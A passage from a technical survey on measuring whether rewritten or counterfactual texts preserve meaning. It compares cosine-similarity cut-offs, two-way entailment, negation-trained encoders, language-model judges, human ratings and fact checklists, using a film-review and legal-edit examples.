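The faithful rewrite scores higher than the reversal in both rows, so the AUROC within each row is 1. But a cut-off of 0.95 would reject the faithful rewrite with few shared words, which scores 0.80, and a cut-off of 0.78 would accept the reversal with many shared words, which scores 0.93. Both cut-offs give a balanced accuracy of 0.75, and no other cut-off does better. These two rewrites are the ones people most naturally write. If they are the only ones in the test set, every cut-off that accepts the faithful rewrite also accepts the reversal.

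In Frias's data, the best cut-offs for texts with many and with few shared words differed by 0.11 to 0.56. Using a single cut-off lowered balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15 compared with using a separate one for each level of overlap. Much of the remaining shortfall probably came from cut-offs that didn't suit the encoder's scale. The deployed check's encoder was also a problem, with an AUROC of 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other when overlap was held constant.

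Frias tried to account for overlap by fitting a rule that combined cosine similarity with the Jaccard index. The rule scored 0.750 on one set of instructions but only 0.533 on a second, separately written set, because the relation between wording and meaning differed between the two.

The study is small, with 10 pairs per cell for each task, so even the best AUROC, 0.90, has an interval from 0.73 to 1.00. One annotator supplied the labels, and a language model generated the texts in the style of short software and clinical instructions. The second set came from a separate session with a model rather than from an independent person. Frias is the only author, works under two company names (Eigenforma and Freemind Labs), and released a testing tool with the paper. The result of 0 out of 56 is the least doubtful because every score was far above the cut-off, but the exact AUROCs need replication.

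A separate study of legal French supports the main point. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, such as changing "doit" (must) to "peut" (may). To compare measures with different scales, Baral calculated how much of a measure's range each edit used up:

share of range = (m(s, s) − m(s, s′)) / (m(s, s) − m(s, u))

Here m is the measure, s is the original sentence, s′ is the edited one and u is an unrelated sentence. For LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder, the rescaled averages were 1.000 for identical sentences, 0.972 for edited ones and 0.292 for unrelated ones. The edit therefore lowered the average by 0.028, about 4% of the 0.708 gap between identical and unrelated sentences. The percentage was even smaller for the other three sentence encoders.

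Simple sanity checks would not reveal this. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), an earlier study of legal meaning, tested whether measures score identical sentences very high and unrelated sentences very low. Baral points out that a measure that only counted shared words could pass both tests.

### Entailment in both directions

A more direct check uses a model trained for natural language inference, the task in SNLI. Such a model takes two texts together and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. If two texts mean the same, each should follow from the other, so a common score is the lower of the two probabilities:

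equivalence = min(P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x))

Both directions are necessary because testing whether the edit follows from the original detects additions, while testing the reverse detects omissions. For example, "The acting was wonderful" follows from our film review, but the review doesn't follow from that sentence, which omits the running time. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) uses the same idea to distinguish equivalent answers from incomplete ones.

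Processing two texts together may be an advantage in itself. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) tested whether models can identify paraphrases among sentence pairs with matched word overlap. Methods that processed both sentences together beat methods that embedded each sentence separately, even when the embedding methods had 49,000 training pairs.

On Baral's legal edits, two-way entailment used 67% of its range, far more than any of the encoders. It would still have failed the sanity check for identical sentences, because the model gave an average probability of only 0.78 that a sentence follows from itself. Baral's test also included no faithful paraphrases, so a measure that rejected everything except an exact copy would have scored 100%. The 67% therefore shows only that two-way entailment responds to changes.

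Entailment models have trouble with faithful rewording. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." Entailment models gave these pairs an average score of only 0.29. A general sentence encoder scored pairs of contradictory answers too high, at an average of 0.91.

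Frias's results also show how much an entailment model's accuracy can vary, with an AUROC of 0.831 on the first set of instructions and 0.533 on the separately written second set. The second set had only 30 changed and 10 faithful rewrites, so the interval is wide (0.36 to 0.71) and the model may still have been moderately useful. But anyone who had tested it only on the first set would have greatly overestimated its performance on the second.

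The two kinds of check can give very different results for the same texts. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), the answers of four language models had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with reference summaries but shared few words with them. The paper takes this as a sign that the models paraphrased the content. Yet an entailment model classified only 3.4% to 9.0% of the answers as entailed and 86% to 90% as neither entailed nor contradicted. It seems more likely that many answers covered the same subject without making the same claims, although differences in length may have made the entailment scores too low.

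Two-way entailment is a suitable check for paraphrases that researchers use as a control. It doesn't work for a whole counterfactual, because the "dreadful" edit would fail for making the change we wanted.

### Encoders trained on negation

Another approach keeps cosine similarity but improves the encoder, since standard training gives negation too little weight. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, collected sentences with both negated and paraphrased versions. They trained an existing encoder, MPNet, on these to place paraphrases close to the original and negations further away, and called the result NegMPNet.

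The table shows how sensitive each encoder was to several kinds of error in translated sentences, on a scale where replacing the whole sentence with an unrelated one scores about 1.

| Error | MPNet | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Different number | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Different name | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The training made NegMPNet much more sensitive to negation and somewhat more sensitive to antonyms. It barely helped with numbers, so NegMPNet would probably still miss a change from two hours to three. NegMPNet also became less sensitive to wrong names and did worse than MPNet at search and at grouping texts by subject.

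*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) trained an encoder, HedgeMPNet, on more varied sentences written by GPT-3.5. The encoder learned to place a sentence close to a hedged version ("I will probably go to school") and far from a negated one ("I will not go to school"). The similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" was 0.81 with MPNet and 0.39 with HedgeMPNet.

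One of their tests, NevIR, has pairs of search queries with contrasting meanings and one matching document for each query. An encoder gets a pair right only if it ranks the two documents correctly for both queries, so random guessing would score 25%. MPNet scored 8% and NegMPNet 18%. HedgeMPNet improved on both with 41%, but still failed on most pairs.

The encoder's training may also be unsuitable for some purposes. Training an encoder to treat a hedged sentence as a near match for the original could make it less sensitive to a change from "must" to "should". That change would matter in a safety instruction, though it might not in a film review.

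Some larger encoders handle negation fairly well without special training. In Cao's hardest test, where random guessing would be right 33% of the time, an encoder with 7 billion parameters identified the correct paraphrase 82% of the time, and reweighting its coordinates raised this to 87%. Two other encoders built on large language models scored below 60% before reweighting, so large, recent encoders do not necessarily handle negation well.

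Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder for the narrower task of comparing answers to a question. It receives the question along with each answer, and they trained it to give correct answers similar embeddings and to separate them from incorrect ones. Using it to estimate language models' uncertainty improved the results in 120 of 126 settings. This is only indirect evidence about whether it can detect preserved meaning, but supplying a question is promising. If the question is "How long was the film?", "two hours" and "120 minutes" should match, while "three hours" should not.

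### Language-model judges and human ratings

A language model can also judge the two texts directly. We can tell it which change we intended, which is a great advantage over an encoder. This probably helped Llama 3 70B in Pauli and colleagues' study of style transfer, where its ratings agreed well with people's on rewrites where cosine similarity failed.

However, the instructions make a large difference. Baral asked a DeepSeek model to rate the edited legal sentences out of 10, deducting one point for each error. It gave an average of 6.69 to sentences whose legal effect had been reversed, because a reversal counted as only one error. When Baral tried a shorter prompt without the list of error types, an edit used up 69% of the range, up from 42%.

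The scores also depended on the direction of the change. Turning a duty into a permission scored 4.72, while the reverse scored 8.02. Both change the law, so the ratings seem to reflect the model's assessment of how serious a change was, not whether the meaning stayed the same.

A yes-or-no question avoids part of this problem. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a judge decided whether two requests would lead to the same edit of a text, by majority vote over three runs. It agreed with a human annotator on 93 of 100 pairs, but on only two of the four where the vote was split. Four cases are too few to show that split votes are less reliable, but having a person check them is a simple precaution.

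Even a small judge may be good enough for short answers. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared judges with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters and found an average difference in accuracy of 1.4%. The smaller judge more often rejected correct answers with less obvious wording. If it did the same with paraphrases, those left in the control group would be unusually literal.

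Human ratings are the usual standard for all these methods, but they depend on what raters are asked. Morris and colleagues warn against asking people how similar two sentences are, because people tend to call sentences similar if they share many words, even when the meanings differ. Cosine similarity has the same weakness. Asking whether the changes preserve the meaning is better, but even then, on average only about half of the ten raters chose the same answer on the five-point scale.

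Experts also disagree. Baral reanalysed five law students' ratings of how well 297 simplified insurance clauses kept their legal meaning. Three of the students gave an average score of 7.61 out of 10, and the other two gave an average of 4.34. On average, each student's ratings had a correlation of only 0.60 with the mean of the others' ratings.

Agreement with such ratings is not enough to validate a measure, either. The difference in length between a clause and its simplified version correlated at 0.64 with the students' average ratings, compared with 0.48 for the best encoder-based measure. Length did well because the students deducted points for errors, and the most common error was omission. But length is almost useless for detecting a change from "must" to "may". The DeepSeek judge correlated at 0.76 and also reacted to the reversals, so it did reasonably well on both tests.

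### A list of facts to keep

The most direct way to check a counterfactual is to list what should change and what should stay the same, then check each item. Researchers already split generated text into short claims in this way to check it for errors. The instructions in *TriQua* (2026) count a reported opinion as a fact about what someone thinks, and include a rule for sentences that mix opinion with fact.

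In our film review, the reviewer praises the acting and states that the film ran for two hours. The edit should reverse the first claim and keep the second. We also need to check that the edited text adds no other claims, because otherwise an edit could add a complaint about the plot and still pass.

| Edit | Opinion of acting is negative | Film still runs two hours | No other new claim | Result |
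|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The acting was dreadful and the film ran two hours." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| "The acting was dreadful and the film ran three hours." | Yes | No | No | Reject |
| "The acting was wonderful and the film ran three hours." | No | No | No | Reject |
| "The performances were superb, and the movie lasted 120 minutes." | No | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| "The acting was dreadful, the film ran two hours and the plot made no sense." | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |

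The list also shows why each edit failed. To check the paraphrase as a control, we would use the same list but require the opinion to stay positive, and the paraphrase would pass. We would still need to test separately whether the "dreadful" edit changes the classifier's prediction.

A person, an entailment model or a language model can check each item. Checking short claims avoids some of the difficulties of comparing whole texts, but errors accumulate across a list. If a checker is right about each item 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all ten items in a list right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). It is worth having a person check important facts, such as whether to withhold or give a drug.

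*DecMetrics* (2025) describes two further problems. Splitting a text into claims can change its meaning, and different ways of splitting it give different scores. An edit that loses one fact out of ten keeps 90% of them, but if the same content is split into five facts and one is lost, the edit keeps only 80%. Reporting which facts were lost is therefore more useful than reporting a percentage. A list of facts can also miss changes in tone or emphasis, which may affect a classifier even if every fact is kept.

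Someone still has to decide which facts an edit should keep, preferably before seeing the edit. This is easy for the film review but harder for a sports report that has to become a business story, since most of its content may have to change. If we decide that the city and the date should stay and the match result may go, we can at least distinguish content the explainer had to remove to change the topic from content it removed unnecessarily.
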